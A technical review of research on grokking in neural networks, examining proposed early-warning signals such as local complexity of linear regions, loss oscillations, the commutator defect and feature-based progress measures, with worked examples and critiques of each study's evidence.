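Tan and Huang studied how a network's outputs change when its inputs are slightly noisy. This depends on the function's shape near each input, which is fairly easy to examine in networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. These networks are piecewise linear, and the linear regions around the training data often grow late in training. The linear mapping number applies the same idea to all of a network's inputs at once, rather than to the area near each one.

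### A patchwork of linear functions

A neuron's pre-activation is the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias. A ReLU neuron is active only where its pre-activation is positive.

Suppose a network has one input x and two neurons in its first layer, A = ReLU(x − 1) and B = ReLU(2x − 6). A switches on at x = 1 and B at x = 3. If the next layer receives y = A − B, the values are:

| Range of x | A | B | y |
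|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | x − 1 | 0 | x − 1 |
| Above 3 | x − 1 | 2x − 6 | 5 − x |

Each of the three ranges is a linear region, and the breakpoints 1 and 3 are the boundaries between them.

Suppose we add a second-layer neuron, C = ReLU(y − 1). Since y equals 1 at both x = 2 and x = 4, C switches on at 2 and off at 4, so this one neuron creates two boundaries. With more inputs, the boundary of a first-layer neuron is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface. The boundaries of later neurons fold wherever they cross a boundary from an earlier layer (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024, *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*). Even modest networks can have an enormous number of regions, so researchers usually estimate how densely the boundaries are packed instead of counting regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), for example,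 studied the total size of the boundaries.

### Counting boundaries near an input

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, introduced a measure called local complexity, which they compute as follows:

1. Choose an input, a radius r and P random perpendicular directions. Moving a distance r forwards and backwards along each direction gives the corners of a small cross-shaped neighbourhood. They usually set P = 25, which gives 50 corners.
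2. Feed the corners into the first layer and count the neurons whose pre-activation is positive at some corners and negative at others. The boundary of each such neuron cuts through the neighbourhood.
3. Pass the corners through that layer and repeat the count in the next one.
4. Add up the counts for all layers, then average over many inputs, typically 1,024.

In the one-input network, the neighborhood of radius 0.2 around an input of 2.1 has corners at 1.9 and 2.3. Neither A nor B changes sign between them, but C's pre-activation goes from −0.1 to 0.3, so the local complexity is 1. At an input of 3.5 with the same radius, no neuron changes sign and the local complexity is 0.

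A large radius can make the count wrong. With an input of 3 and a radius of 1.5, the corners are at 1.5 and 4.5. B changes sign, but y is 0.5 at both corners, so C appears not to change. The method counts one boundary where there are three, because it checks only the corners and misses the fold between them.

Depth adds to the problem because each layer can distort the neighbourhood before the next layer receives it. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images, Humayun and colleagues found that this distortion grew almost exponentially with depth at large radii but stayed low for r up to 0.014. They used r = 0.005 in most experiments. They also compared their counts with SplineCam, which finds the exact regions in a two-dimensional slice of the input space. Both methods showed the same pattern of falls and rises over 20 checkpoints of a small perceptron.

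The number of boundaries is only a proxy for the number of regions. Three lines can divide a flat area into four to seven regions, depending on how they cross. Balestriero and colleagues note that the boundary count gives an upper bound on the number of regions if the neighbourhood is small enough to contain no folds.

Many transformers use GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU, and therefore have no exact linear regions. One can still count sign changes, but they mark the middle of a gradual bend. Far from the bend, the two functions nearly agree (GeLU maps 3 to 2.996, for example). If weight decay halves a neuron's weights and bias, the sign changes stay in the same place but the bend becomes twice as wide in input space, so the function can change while the count stays the same.

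### When do the boundaries move away?

Humayun and colleagues found that in most of their networks, local complexity fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again. They call the final fall "region migration" because the boundaries of the linear regions move away from the data and gather near the decision boundary, where the network switches from one answer to another.

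Balestriero and colleagues used SplineCam to show this migration in a slice through three MNIST training images, first when the network had just fitted its data and again after about 37 times as much training. The later slice had half as many regions, and nearly all of them had moved to the decision boundary. Late in the training of another MNIST network, Humayun and colleagues counted 88,362 and 123,156 regions in two areas near the decision boundary, compared with 32,018 and 33,273 in two areas of the same size further away.

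The final descent does not have a fixed place relative to the rise in test accuracy:

| Network and data | Start of the final descent |
|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | After; test accuracy peaks during the first descent |
| Perceptron with enlarged starting weights, MNIST | Reportedly before the delayed rise |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | After; test accuracy peaks during the ascent |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | Probably after, but the order is not stated |
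| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | After test accuracy levels off |
| ResNet18, Imagenette | Probably after, but the order is not stated |
| Transformer, modular addition | During grokking |
| Character-level language model, Shakespeare | Before test accuracy peaks |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, Imagenette has ten classes of larger ones, and ResNet18 is a standard 18-layer image network. In the language model, local complexity peaked at about step 197 of more than 370,000, so its final descent began very early in training.

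Only two of these settings, modular addition and the perceptron with enlarged starting weights, involve grokking in the sense of delayed generalization. Humayun and colleagues write that the final descent always precedes the onset of delayed generalization or robustness, but they do not say by how long. For modular addition, they say only that the migration occurs during grokking. The inputs in modular addition are discrete symbols, so the small neighbourhoods must contain internal vectors that no pair of numbers produces.

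The perceptron with enlarged starting weights is the better candidate for an early warning, but its local complexity curve has an extra peak. *Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* (2023) reports almost no first descent in this setting and a second rise just before delayed generalization. An alarm triggered by the first fall from a peak might go off in the dip between the two rises. The experiment also uses the small-data MNIST setup whose weaknesses Chou and colleagues pointed out.

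A more serious problem is that boundaries also migrate in networks that can't generalize. Humayun and colleagues trained perceptrons on MNIST images with random labels, which the networks could only memorize. With more images, the ascent lasted longer and the migration came later, but they report that it still occurred. As negative controls, these runs show that treating the final descent as a sign of coming generalization would produce false alarms.

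### Is delayed robustness a form of grokking?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack, repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the loss and keeps the change to each pixel within a limit ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.03 allows a change of about 8 brightness levels out of 255.

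Humayun and colleagues tested their networks against PGD attacks throughout training. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the attacked test images began to rise after about 10,000 steps, long after ordinary test accuracy had risen, and nearly matched ordinary accuracy by step 200,000. They call this delayed robustness and consider it a form of grokking, in which the network generalizes late to a harder set of test examples. On this basis, they claim that deep networks "always grok", even when ordinary generalization is not delayed.

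Ordinary test accuracy and adversarial robustness sometimes both rise late. In the MNIST perceptron with enlarged starting weights, accuracy rose late on both ordinary and adversarial test images, and the authors report delayed robustness on modular addition as well. But a late rise in both doesn't show that they share a cause. In the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 runs, ordinary test accuracy was already high before the boundaries migrated, so the migration can't have caused it.

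Weight decay might help separate delayed generalization from region migration, since Liu and colleagues found that stronger weight decay makes delayed generalization happen earlier. The evidence on its effect on migration is mixed. Humayun and colleagues list weight decay as delaying adversarial grokking on MNIST, but they also say in the same paper that it can delay or hasten migration, depending on its strength. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, found that the late drop appeared to come earlier with stronger weight decay in a shallow network on MNIST. This evidence doesn't yet settle whether the two delays share a mechanism.

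A network can also look robust only because the attack fails. PGD relies on the gradient, and long training can push a network's output scores so far apart that the gradient becomes too small to guide the attack. This problem, called gradient masking, is a reasonable concern here because most of the longer runs used no weight decay. The main attack also took only 10 steps on most datasets, though 100 on MNIST.

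AutoAttack is a stronger test because it combines several attacks, including Square, which searches at random and uses no gradients. Humayun and colleagues report in their appendix that robustness to AutoAttack again increased late in training. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used AutoAttack more widely and found late gains in robustness in a perceptron, ResNet18, two vision transformers and a small language model. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

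But most of their attacks were very weak. They used ε = 0.03 on MNIST but only 0.0025 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, one-twelfth of the smallest limit in the earlier PGD experiments. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is less than one brightness level. They also ran the gradient-based attacks for only 10 steps, with five restarts, and did not use Square on the language models. The results are good evidence that sensitivity to tiny changes falls late in training, but much weaker evidence of robustness to the larger changes allowed in the PGD experiments. Some networks also do well against AutoAttack but fail against attacks designed specifically for them.

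Low local complexity within the usual radius of 0.005 can't by itself explain why an attack that changes every pixel by 0.03 fails. On MNIST's 784 pixels, such an attack moves the image a distance of 0.03 × √784 = 0.84, about 170 times that radius. The SplineCam pictures are more relevant, because they show large regions extending well beyond the measured neighbourhoods.

### Keeping the boundaries close

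Batch normalization is one way to interfere with region migration. For each neuron, it subtracts the mean pre-activation over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Many image networks use it because it makes training faster and more reliable.

Batch normalization also moves the neuron's boundary toward the data. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 and receives the inputs 2, 3 and 7. Their mean is 4, so batch normalization places the boundary at 4 (ignoring a learned shift that it usually adds afterwards). The average squared distance from the inputs to the boundary is 4.7, the lowest possible value. A boundary at 0 would give 20.7. *Batch Normalization Explained* (2022) proved that the method places each layer's boundaries as close to the training data as possible.

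When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalization to their convolutional network on CIFAR-10, local complexity was higher, the initial descent disappeared and the later migration was weaker. Accuracy on adversarial examples no longer rose late in training. In a ResNet18 with batch normalization trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept increasing, with no sign of migration.

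This supports a link between region migration and robustness, although batch normalization changes many other things about training. It also suggests that ordinary generalization doesn't require thinning, since networks with batch normalization often generalize very well. Balestriero and colleagues describe batch normalization as competing with this kind of grokking, because it pulls boundaries toward the data when they have to move away for grokking to occur.

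### What does the theory explain?

Patel and Montúfar define local complexity differently, as the average density of boundaries near the data when small random noise is added to each bias. This makes the measure less sensitive to the exact position of any one boundary and easier to analyse. For a single neuron ReLU(wx − β), the density at x is

f(x) = |w| ρ(wx),

where ρ is a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation σ, the size of the noise.

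With σ = 0.1, neuron A from the earlier example has a density of 4.0 at its breakpoint, and neuron B has a density of 8.0 at its breakpoint because its weight is 2, so the same noise moves the breakpoint half as far. Halving B's weight and bias would leave the breakpoint at 3 but reduce the density there to 4.0 and raise it at points slightly further away. Shrinking weights can therefore change this version of local complexity without moving any boundaries, but it can't change the count of sign changes unless boundaries move.

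Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity gives an upper bound on the network's total variation, the average steepness of its output around the data. A flatter function is harder to attack with small changes to the input. But the bound also depends on how strongly the later layers amplify their inputs, so if that amplification grows, total variation can rise while local complexity falls.

Their MNIST experiments show both possibilities. In a perceptron with starting weights twice the usual size, local complexity and total variation dropped together late in training as adversarial accuracy rose. With standard starting weights, adversarial accuracy still rose as local complexity fell, but total variation sometimes increased. They attribute this to greater amplification by the later layers. The theorem still holds when total variation increases, but it doesn't explain why the network became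 more robust. They saw similar late changes on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, although their perceptrons performed poorly on those datasets.

The theory also connects local complexity to two measures from earlier sections, weight norm and local rank. Local complexity has an upper limit proportional to the weight norm raised to the power of the number of layers, so halving the norm of a four-layer network lowers that limit by a factor of 16. Local rank is the number of input directions to which a layer responds near a given example. On artificial data, its correlation with local complexity was between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the layer. On MNIST, local rank changed in a more complicated way but dropped at roughly the same time as the final descent.

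None of this predicts when the final descent will begin. Patel and Montúfar call the training dynamics an open problem and leave bounding generalization error in terms of local complexity to future work. Humayun and colleagues say it is unclear why the migration comes so late.

### A few very large activations

Fahradyan and colleagues propose a cause for the migration. In many trained networks, a few internal values, called massive activations, become orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Shortcut connections between layers can carry them through most of the network.

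A large activation can move an example away from a neuron's boundary. The distance to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where x is now the input to that neuron's layer. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, the point (1, 1) is 0.4 from the boundary, but (10, 1) is 5.8 away. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large activation keeps every boundary out of a neighbourhood, provided each neuron gives enough weight to that activation. Their proof covers perceptrons with shortcut connections, but not attention or normalization layers.

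They tested the idea by setting the largest activations to zero in trained networks. They measured consistency, the share of predictions that an attack leaves unchanged, whether or not those predictions are correct:

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| Small vision transformer | Largest 4 | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
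| Shakespeare language model | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| Shakespeare language model | Largest 4 | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| Pythia language model, 160 million parameters | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia language model, 160 million parameters | Largest 6 | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen activations had little effect on any of these measures. The large activations clearly help keep the boundaries away from the data. It is less clear whether the boundaries' return caused the loss of robustness, because removing the large activations also badly damaged the networks. A better control would remove something else that lowers accuracy by the same amount without moving the boundaries.

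In a larger Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, local complexity fell relatively early in training, as massive activations and adversarial accuracy rose, without a long delay after ordinary accuracy levelled off. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that the migration happened earlier because the training set was much larger. That would fit the MNIST experiments, where increasing the training set from 1,000 images to 60,000 also made the migration happen sooner.

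## Can early training behaviour predict whether and when a run will grok?

The measures so far describe a network's state through its weights, its outputs, or the shape of the loss around it. Other measures track how training moves from one step to the next. Some of these signals appear within the first few hundred steps, so they could save most of a run's compute if they predicted its outcome.

### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

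In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues tested whether oscillations in the loss at the very start of training could predict grokking. They were building on an earlier observation that grokking tends to occur together with slingshots, which are sudden, recurring spikes in the loss. They trained a two-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 across a grid of weight decays and learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). For each setting, they compared the oscillation of the training loss over the first 400 steps with validation accuracy at step 10,000.

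They treat the loss curve as a signal, like a sound recording. A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves with different frequencies, and the squared height of each wave shows how much of the signal's energy lies at that frequency. Three numbers called the Hjorth parameters, first used on recordings of brain activity, summarize the result. Activity is the variance of the signal. Mobility is the square root of the variance of its step-to-step changes divided by the variance of the signal itself, so it is higher for faster oscillations. Complexity is the mobility of the changes divided by the mobility of the signal, which gives 1 for a pure sine wave. (The paper's formula for complexity omits the division.)

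Suppose eight successive loss readings are 4.1, 3.4, 2.9, 2.6, 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.6. They combine a straight fall of 0.5 per step with a wave that adds or subtracts 0.1. Subtracting the straight line leaves only the wave, which repeats every four readings and has an activity of 0.01, a mobility of 1.41 and a complexity of 1. If the wave instead switched between +0.1 and −0.1 at every step, its activity would still be 0.01, but its mobility would be 2.

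The original eight readings have a variance of 1.32, and 99% of it comes from the fall, so the slow changes have to be removed before the oscillation can be measured. The paper describes a low-pass filter that removes constants, straight lines and smooth curves, but a low-pass filter keeps slow changes and removes fast ones, so the operation described is a high-pass filter. The abstract also describes the method as measuring low-frequency components, which probably means waves that are slower than the jitter between single steps but faster than the overall fall. The paper gives no cutoff. With a literal low-pass filter, the "oscillation energy" would mostly measure how far the loss falls in 400 steps, which depends directly on the learning rate.

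### Do the oscillations add anything to the settings?

The map of oscillation energy across the grid resembled the map of final accuracy. Notsawo and colleagues conclude that early oscillations can indicate that a run will grok later, but they don't give a threshold for predicting this or a false-alarm rate.

The signal could at best predict whether a run will generalize, because the method doesn't estimate when. It also doesn't distinguish delayed generalization from other generalization, because the method's definition of grokking includes every run that generalizes. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, calls the method a "whether-classifier" and uses its oscillation feature as a baseline, but gives no separate score for that feature.

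The runs in the grid that had not generalized by step 10,000 differed from the successful ones in learning rate, weight decay or both, and these settings affect the oscillations as well as the outcome. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, a plain gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is 100, a learning rate of 0.005 halves the distance at every step and the loss falls smoothly. A learning rate of 0.021 overshoots the minimum and lands 10% further away on the other side, so the loss rises by 21%. As with the early peak in synergy, the settings alone might therefore predict the outcome as well as the oscillations do. A fair test would compare different seeds at the same settings.

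Even within the grid, large learning rates increased the oscillations without leading to grokking, so more oscillation does not always mean a better chance of grokking. Networks generalized most often with small learning rates and small weight decay. Notsawo and colleagues say that either a positive or a negative correlation could be informative, so on a new task one would first have to train many runs to the end to learn whether more oscillation makes grokking more or less likely. When they limited the size of the gradient to reduce the later spikes, the network still generalized, but more slowly.

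Some of the failed runs may also have been slow to generalize. In their example with half the pairs, the network memorized before step 300 and generalized near step 7,000, so a network learning at less than 70% of that speed would have counted as a failure. They propose giving up on a run after 1.09 × 10¹⁵ r^(−7.73) + 1,443 steps plus a margin of 1,000, where r appears to be the training share in percent. For half the pairs, this rule would have stopped the example run near step 2,500, before it generalized.

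### The order of two batches

The commutator defect is a more elaborate signal. Xu (2026) introduced it for modular arithmetic in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, and the study of early-warning signals extended it to SCAN and Dyck. The evidence for it is easier to check because Xu reports individual runs.

Networks often train on small random batches of examples. Take two batches, A and B, and compute where the weights end up after a step on A followed by a step on B, and after the same steps in the opposite order. If the gradients do not change as the weights move, the order makes no difference. The defect is

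D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖),

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two end points and ηg_A and ηg_B are the first steps on each batch.

For example, suppose a network has one weight, currently 2. The loss is ½θ² on batch A and 2(θ − 1)² on batch B, and the learning rate is 0.1. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 1.8 and then 1.48. Training on B and then A takes it to 1.6 and then 1.44. The end points differ by 0.04 and the first steps have lengths 0.2 and 0.4, so D = 0.04 / (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.5.

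Xu takes the median of several such measurements, nine on modular arithmetic and five on the other tasks. The alarm goes off when this median exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, the median of the first three readings. Each measurement requires four gradients, so taking five of them every 100 to 500 steps adds 4 to 20% to the number of gradients computed in training. The method needs no test labels.

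Xu describes D as a measure of curvature, but it also depends on the length of the gradients. If the curvature stayed the same and both gradients became ten times shorter, the numerator would shrink about 10-fold and the denominator 100-fold. D would then grow about tenfold, which alone could set off the alarm. Gradients do shrink once a network has memorized its training pairs, although the curvature usually falls too, which counteracts this. Recording the gradient lengths alongside D would show how much of its rise they explain.

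### How much notice does the defect give?

Xu trained transformers on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, using half the pairs for training. The models grokked four of the operations, with three seeds each. In all 12 of these runs, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before the 90% onset, with an average lead of 1,117 steps. Xu reports a sign test with p = 2⁻¹², but this shows only that the alarm reliably comes before the onset, and the memorization step would pass the same test.

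Xu repeated the experiment at six learning rates, and the same four operations always grokked. If every seed did so, there were 72 grokking runs, but only 43 had a detectable alarm from which Xu could measure lead time. The lead time depends heavily on the learning rate. It averaged 95% of the time to onset at the lowest rate and 24% at the second-highest.

On SCAN, Xu found an alarm before the onset in 11 of 12 grokking runs, and the twelfth gave no alarm. On Dyck, all 15 grokking runs listed gave one. These leads use a strict onset, 98% accuracy at three evaluations in a row. Xu also gives the step at which accuracy first reached 95% for six combinations of task and seed:

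| Task and seed | Alarm | 95% first reached | 98% sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 |

With the 95% onset, the average lead drops from 4,733 steps to 800 on Dyck and from 5,767 to 2,033 on SCAN.

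The Dyck rows also show that the alarm is little help in predicting when a network will generalize. It went off at step 200 in all three runs, but the strict onset ranged from step 2,900 to step 7,500. Step 200 is about as early as the rule allows, because the baseline needs three readings and these come every 100 steps. In two SCAN runs at a higher learning rate, the alarm went off at step 1,500, and the networks generalized at steps 4,000 and 16,000.

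Xu nonetheless finds that the lead time is closely related to the onset step. It is proportional to the onset step raised to a power of 1.27 on modular arithmetic, 1.18 on SCAN and 1.13 on Dyck. Xu argues that, because these exponents are above 1, the lead time is a larger share of the onset step in slower runs.

A relation like this appears even if the alarm carries no information, because the lead is the onset step minus the alarm step. If we replace the defect with a fixed alarm at step 1,000 in each of the 11 SCAN runs, fitting the same formula gives an exponent of 1.21 and explains 98.5% of the variation, compared with 1.18 and 99.0% for the defect. The formula also can't hold for very slow runs. For the slowest SCAN run, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, but that network generalized at step 115,000.

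### False alarms and interventions

The two modular operations that never grokked are useful negative controls because they had the same weight decay as the others. Their defect rose to 30–50 times its baseline, well past the ten-times threshold. In the grokking runs it rose at least 513-fold, so the final size of the rise separates the groups perfectly. But Xu notes that the curves overlap early on, when a prediction would be useful. Operations that normally grok also showed comparable growth when trained without weight decay, but they did not generalize. Xu therefore calls the rise necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

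Xu reports no false positives in six SCAN and Dyck controls without weight decay, but this means only that none of the controls grokked. Xu does not say how many of them triggered the defect alarm.

Xu also tested whether the defect helps cause grokking. In one experiment on modular arithmetic, Xu took the 16 main directions in which the weights had moved during an earlier run and, from step 500 onwards, weakened the part of the gradient outside them. Weakening it by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing it entirely stopped all 12 runs from grokking. Using 16 random directions instead had almost no effect at intermediate strengths, which Xu takes as evidence that the learned directions matter.

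That control is weaker than it looks. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so the procedure shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor. AdamW largely cancels this by dividing by the gradient's typical size. Complete removal confines about 290,000 weights to 16 directions, which also prevented grokking when the directions were random.

Increasing the defect had a different effect on each task. On modular arithmetic, pushing the weights in the direction in which the two orders differ did not change when grokking occurred. On Dyck, a push brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On SCAN, a push prevented it, while mild noise led to grokking at about step 8,500. Xu describes this as 32% faster than the fastest untreated run, but that run took about 9,500 steps, so the gain is 11%. In the main SCAN experiments, untreated networks with the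 same learning rate had all grokked by step 7,200.

### Avalanches in the gradient

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, borrows a method from models of earthquakes. This method is separate from the output-based alarm of Wang and colleagues. It places all N weights on a randomly generated graph, which does not follow the network's own connections. Any weight whose gradient is among the largest 10% passes 30% of it to its neighbours in equal shares. This may push some neighbours over the threshold, so that they do the same. The size of this avalanche is the total number of times a weight passes on part of its gradient.

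Wang repeats this for networks of different sizes and fits the size of the largest avalanche to N^D, where N is the number of weights and D is the avalanche dimension. If a network has ten times as many weights, D is 1 when its largest avalanche is ten times as large, and about 1.12 when it is 13 times as large. Gradients made of independent random numbers give a D of about 1.

In the first experiments, D rose from 0.90 to 1.20 as small networks learned exclusive-or. The training and test data were the same four examples, so there was no delayed generalization. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) then trained transformers on 80% of the pairs for addition modulo 59, and D fell from 1.12 before the onset of grokking to 0.92 after it.

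This study did include runs that never generalized, and their D stayed above 1. Wang reports that the two groups separated 100 to 200 epochs before grokking, with D at 1.02 and 1.75 at epoch 100, and proposes D as an early warning. But grokking began anywhere from epoch 29 to epoch 3,000 across the networks, so some of the successful ones may already have generalized by epoch 100. The two groups also contained different mixes of network widths, which matters because D is a slope across sizes.

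The crossing at D = 1 is even less useful as a warning. It appears only after Wang lines up the curves by each network's known onset, and no crossing is evident in ordinary training time. Since D requires networks of several sizes, one can't compute it for a single run.

### Signals from physics and tipping points

Howe reports that Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived a spectral indicator and applied it to four kinds of transition in neural networks. The indicator is modelled on heat capacity, the heat needed to raise a material's temperature by one degree, which often changes sharply at a phase transition. Hennick and Corlouer report neither a lead time nor a false-alarm rate, so the indicator's behaviour in runs that never generalize is unknown. This matters because Howe's own label-free spectral probe appeared to give 34,200 steps of notice but then raised false alarms on new runs that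 could not generalize.

Researchers who study tipping points in other systems often look for critical slowing down. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) explains that a system close to a tipping point recovers slowly from small disturbances. Its fluctuations grow, and each reading becomes more similar to the one before, which raises the lag-1 autocorrelation.

A simple model shows why the two go together. Suppose that at each step a system keeps a fraction φ of its distance from equilibrium and receives a random push with variance 1:

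| Fraction kept, φ | Steps to recover halfway | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 | 0.99 |

One could compute the same statistics from a network's training loss, but the model's assumptions may not hold during a plateau. The random pushes come mainly from the choice of batches, so a network that trains on all its examples at every step lacks this noise. The size of the fluctuations can also change just because the loss is falling, and slingshots raise the variance whether or not a transition is near. A useful test would need to include runs that memorize but never generalize, to see whether their variance and autocorrelation also rise.

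A related measure uses the variance between runs. In *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) model training as a process in which similar parts of a network merge, and track the size of the largest merged group. When two equal groups merge, the variance of this size across runs, divided by its squared mean, peaks at 1/8. They found a series of such peaks in several kinds of network, including a transformer trained on modular arithmetic. In their model, the peak comes when the groups have already merged in a third of the runs, so it marks a transition under way across many runs and can't be used to predict one in a single run.

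## Do measures of the learned features give earlier notice than measures of complexity?

Complexity measures such as weight norm and effective rank are defined the same way whether the network adds numbers or classifies photographs. Measures of learned features target the particular structure that solves the task, and might detect it while it is still too weak to affect test accuracy.

### Restricted and excluded loss

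Nanda and colleagues worked out how their transformer adds modulo 113. The transformer places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at ka/113 turns, ignoring whole turns. With k = 14, the number 100 sits at 0.389 of a turn and 20 at 0.478. These add up to 0.867, the position of the correct answer, 7. Each possible answer gets a score equal to the cosine of its angle from that point. On one circle, the nearest wrong answer scores 99.8% as much as the right one, so the network adds the scores from five circles, whose frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) are called its key frequencies.

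To track this solution, Nanda and colleagues rewrote the answer scores for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves in a and b. For the restricted loss, they kept only the constant term and the waves that the five circles produce. For the excluded loss, they deleted only those waves and computed the loss on the training pairs. A memorized table of answers should be spread over all the waves, so deleting a few hardly affects it, but a network that relies on the circles gets much worse. A falling restricted loss and a rising excluded loss therefore both indicate progress toward the general solution.

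The excluded loss began to rise around step 1,400 and the restricted loss began to fall in the same phase, while the test loss stayed flat until about step 9,400. That is up to 8,000 steps of notice. However, the sum of squared weights also fell during this phase, so the feature measures did not clearly give earlier notice than the weight norm. Their advantage over the norm is that they indicate a specific solution.

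The main problem with using measures of the learned features for early notice is that they rely on hindsight. Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by analysing the finished network, and another run may learn different ones. A run that never generalizes has no finished solution to take frequencies from, so we can't count false alarms in the usual way.

The earlier notice also depends on measuring loss rather than accuracy. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) computed restricted and excluded accuracy for addition modulo 197, and both closely tracked ordinary test accuracy. Loss can reflect a small shift toward the right answers before the network's top choices change.

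### A simpler measure, and what it picks up

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Progress Measures* that such measures describe the weights in the region that weight decay leads to, without proof that weights there must have these properties. They also consider Fourier analysis too complex to be practical. They argue that weight decay spaces the number embeddings more evenly, and propose tracking the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, counting p − 1 and 0 as consecutive.

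This distance changed almost in step with the test loss for four moduli between 47 and 379. It needs no data, so it could replace the test loss where labels are missing, but it gives no earlier notice than the test loss does.

The distance also probably doesn't measure the circles. Consecutive numbers are close together on a circle only if the frequency k is small, and at k = 52 they are almost opposite each other. If an embedding used the five key frequencies above equally, the typical distance between consecutive numbers would be 18% larger than in a random embedding of the same size. A fall in the distance would then have to come from the embeddings shrinking.

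Gu and colleagues' theory implies that false alarms are possible, because generalization requires both even spacing and training pairs that cover the addition table well. When they withheld 68 of the 97 rows from training, test accuracy never passed 8%, although weight decay should still even out the spacing in such a run. In deeper transformers, test accuracy swung widely while the distance kept falling.

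### Neurons that share a frequency

Checking whether the neurons agree on a frequency, whichever it is, avoids some of the hindsight. Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, averaged each hidden neuron's output over all pairs with the same sum, found its strongest frequency, and counted how many neurons shared the most common one. The resulting score is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when all the neurons agree. With p = 97 and 512 neurons, the threshold of 0.8 requires 412 of them to agree.

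In nine runs of modular addition, the score crossed the threshold 500 to 3,000 steps before the 95% onset, with a mean lead of 1,722 steps. Truong cites this result to show that one measure can change before a transition and another after it.

Sivasankar no longer relies on it. In a revised version, retitled *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar acknowledges that the first version gave different synchronization steps for the same run (1,500 in one table and 2,500 in another). The original significance test shuffled frequencies among neurons, which can't change how many neurons share a frequency. Sivasankar also withdrew the claim that synchronization causes grokking, because the supporting experiment changed the weight decay, not the synchronization itself.

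The revision studies multiplication and several other operations. Memorization came before the onset in all 179 runs that grokked, so a signal is not distinctive just because it also comes before the onset. The synchronization step had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the onset step, so it poorly predicts when a network will generalize.

### Distances between classes

Golwala's inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) requires no theory of how the network solves the task. It uses the features just before the final layer for up to 1,500 labelled test examples, and divides the average squared distance between class centres by the average squared distance from each example to its own class centre.

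Suppose a feature has values 0 and 2 for class A and 5 and 7 for class B. The class centres are 1 and 6, so the squared distance between them is 25. The variance within each class is 1, so the ratio is 25/1 = 25. Doubling every value leaves the ratio unchanged.

The alarm fires when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Only the first row below covers more than one run:

| Setting | 95% onset | Lead, in steps |
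|---|---|---|
| Multiplication modulo 97, eight seeds | 4,200 to 5,900 | 500 to 1,300 |
| Addition modulo 97 | 4,400 | 400 |
| Division modulo 97 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| Permutations of five objects | 20,200 | 14,800 |
| Training on 20% of the pairs | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| Training on 40% of the pairs | 3,000 | −500 |
| Training on 50% of the pairs | 3,100 | 0 |

Golwala summarizes the leads as 9 to 73% of the training budget, but these are percentages of the onset step. The permutation run lasted 40,000 steps, so its lead was 37% of the budget. The weight norm alarm had a similarly long lead in that run, so this is not specific to ILDR. The last two rows are weak evidence about the ratio, because the rule can't fire before it has its baseline at step 3,000.

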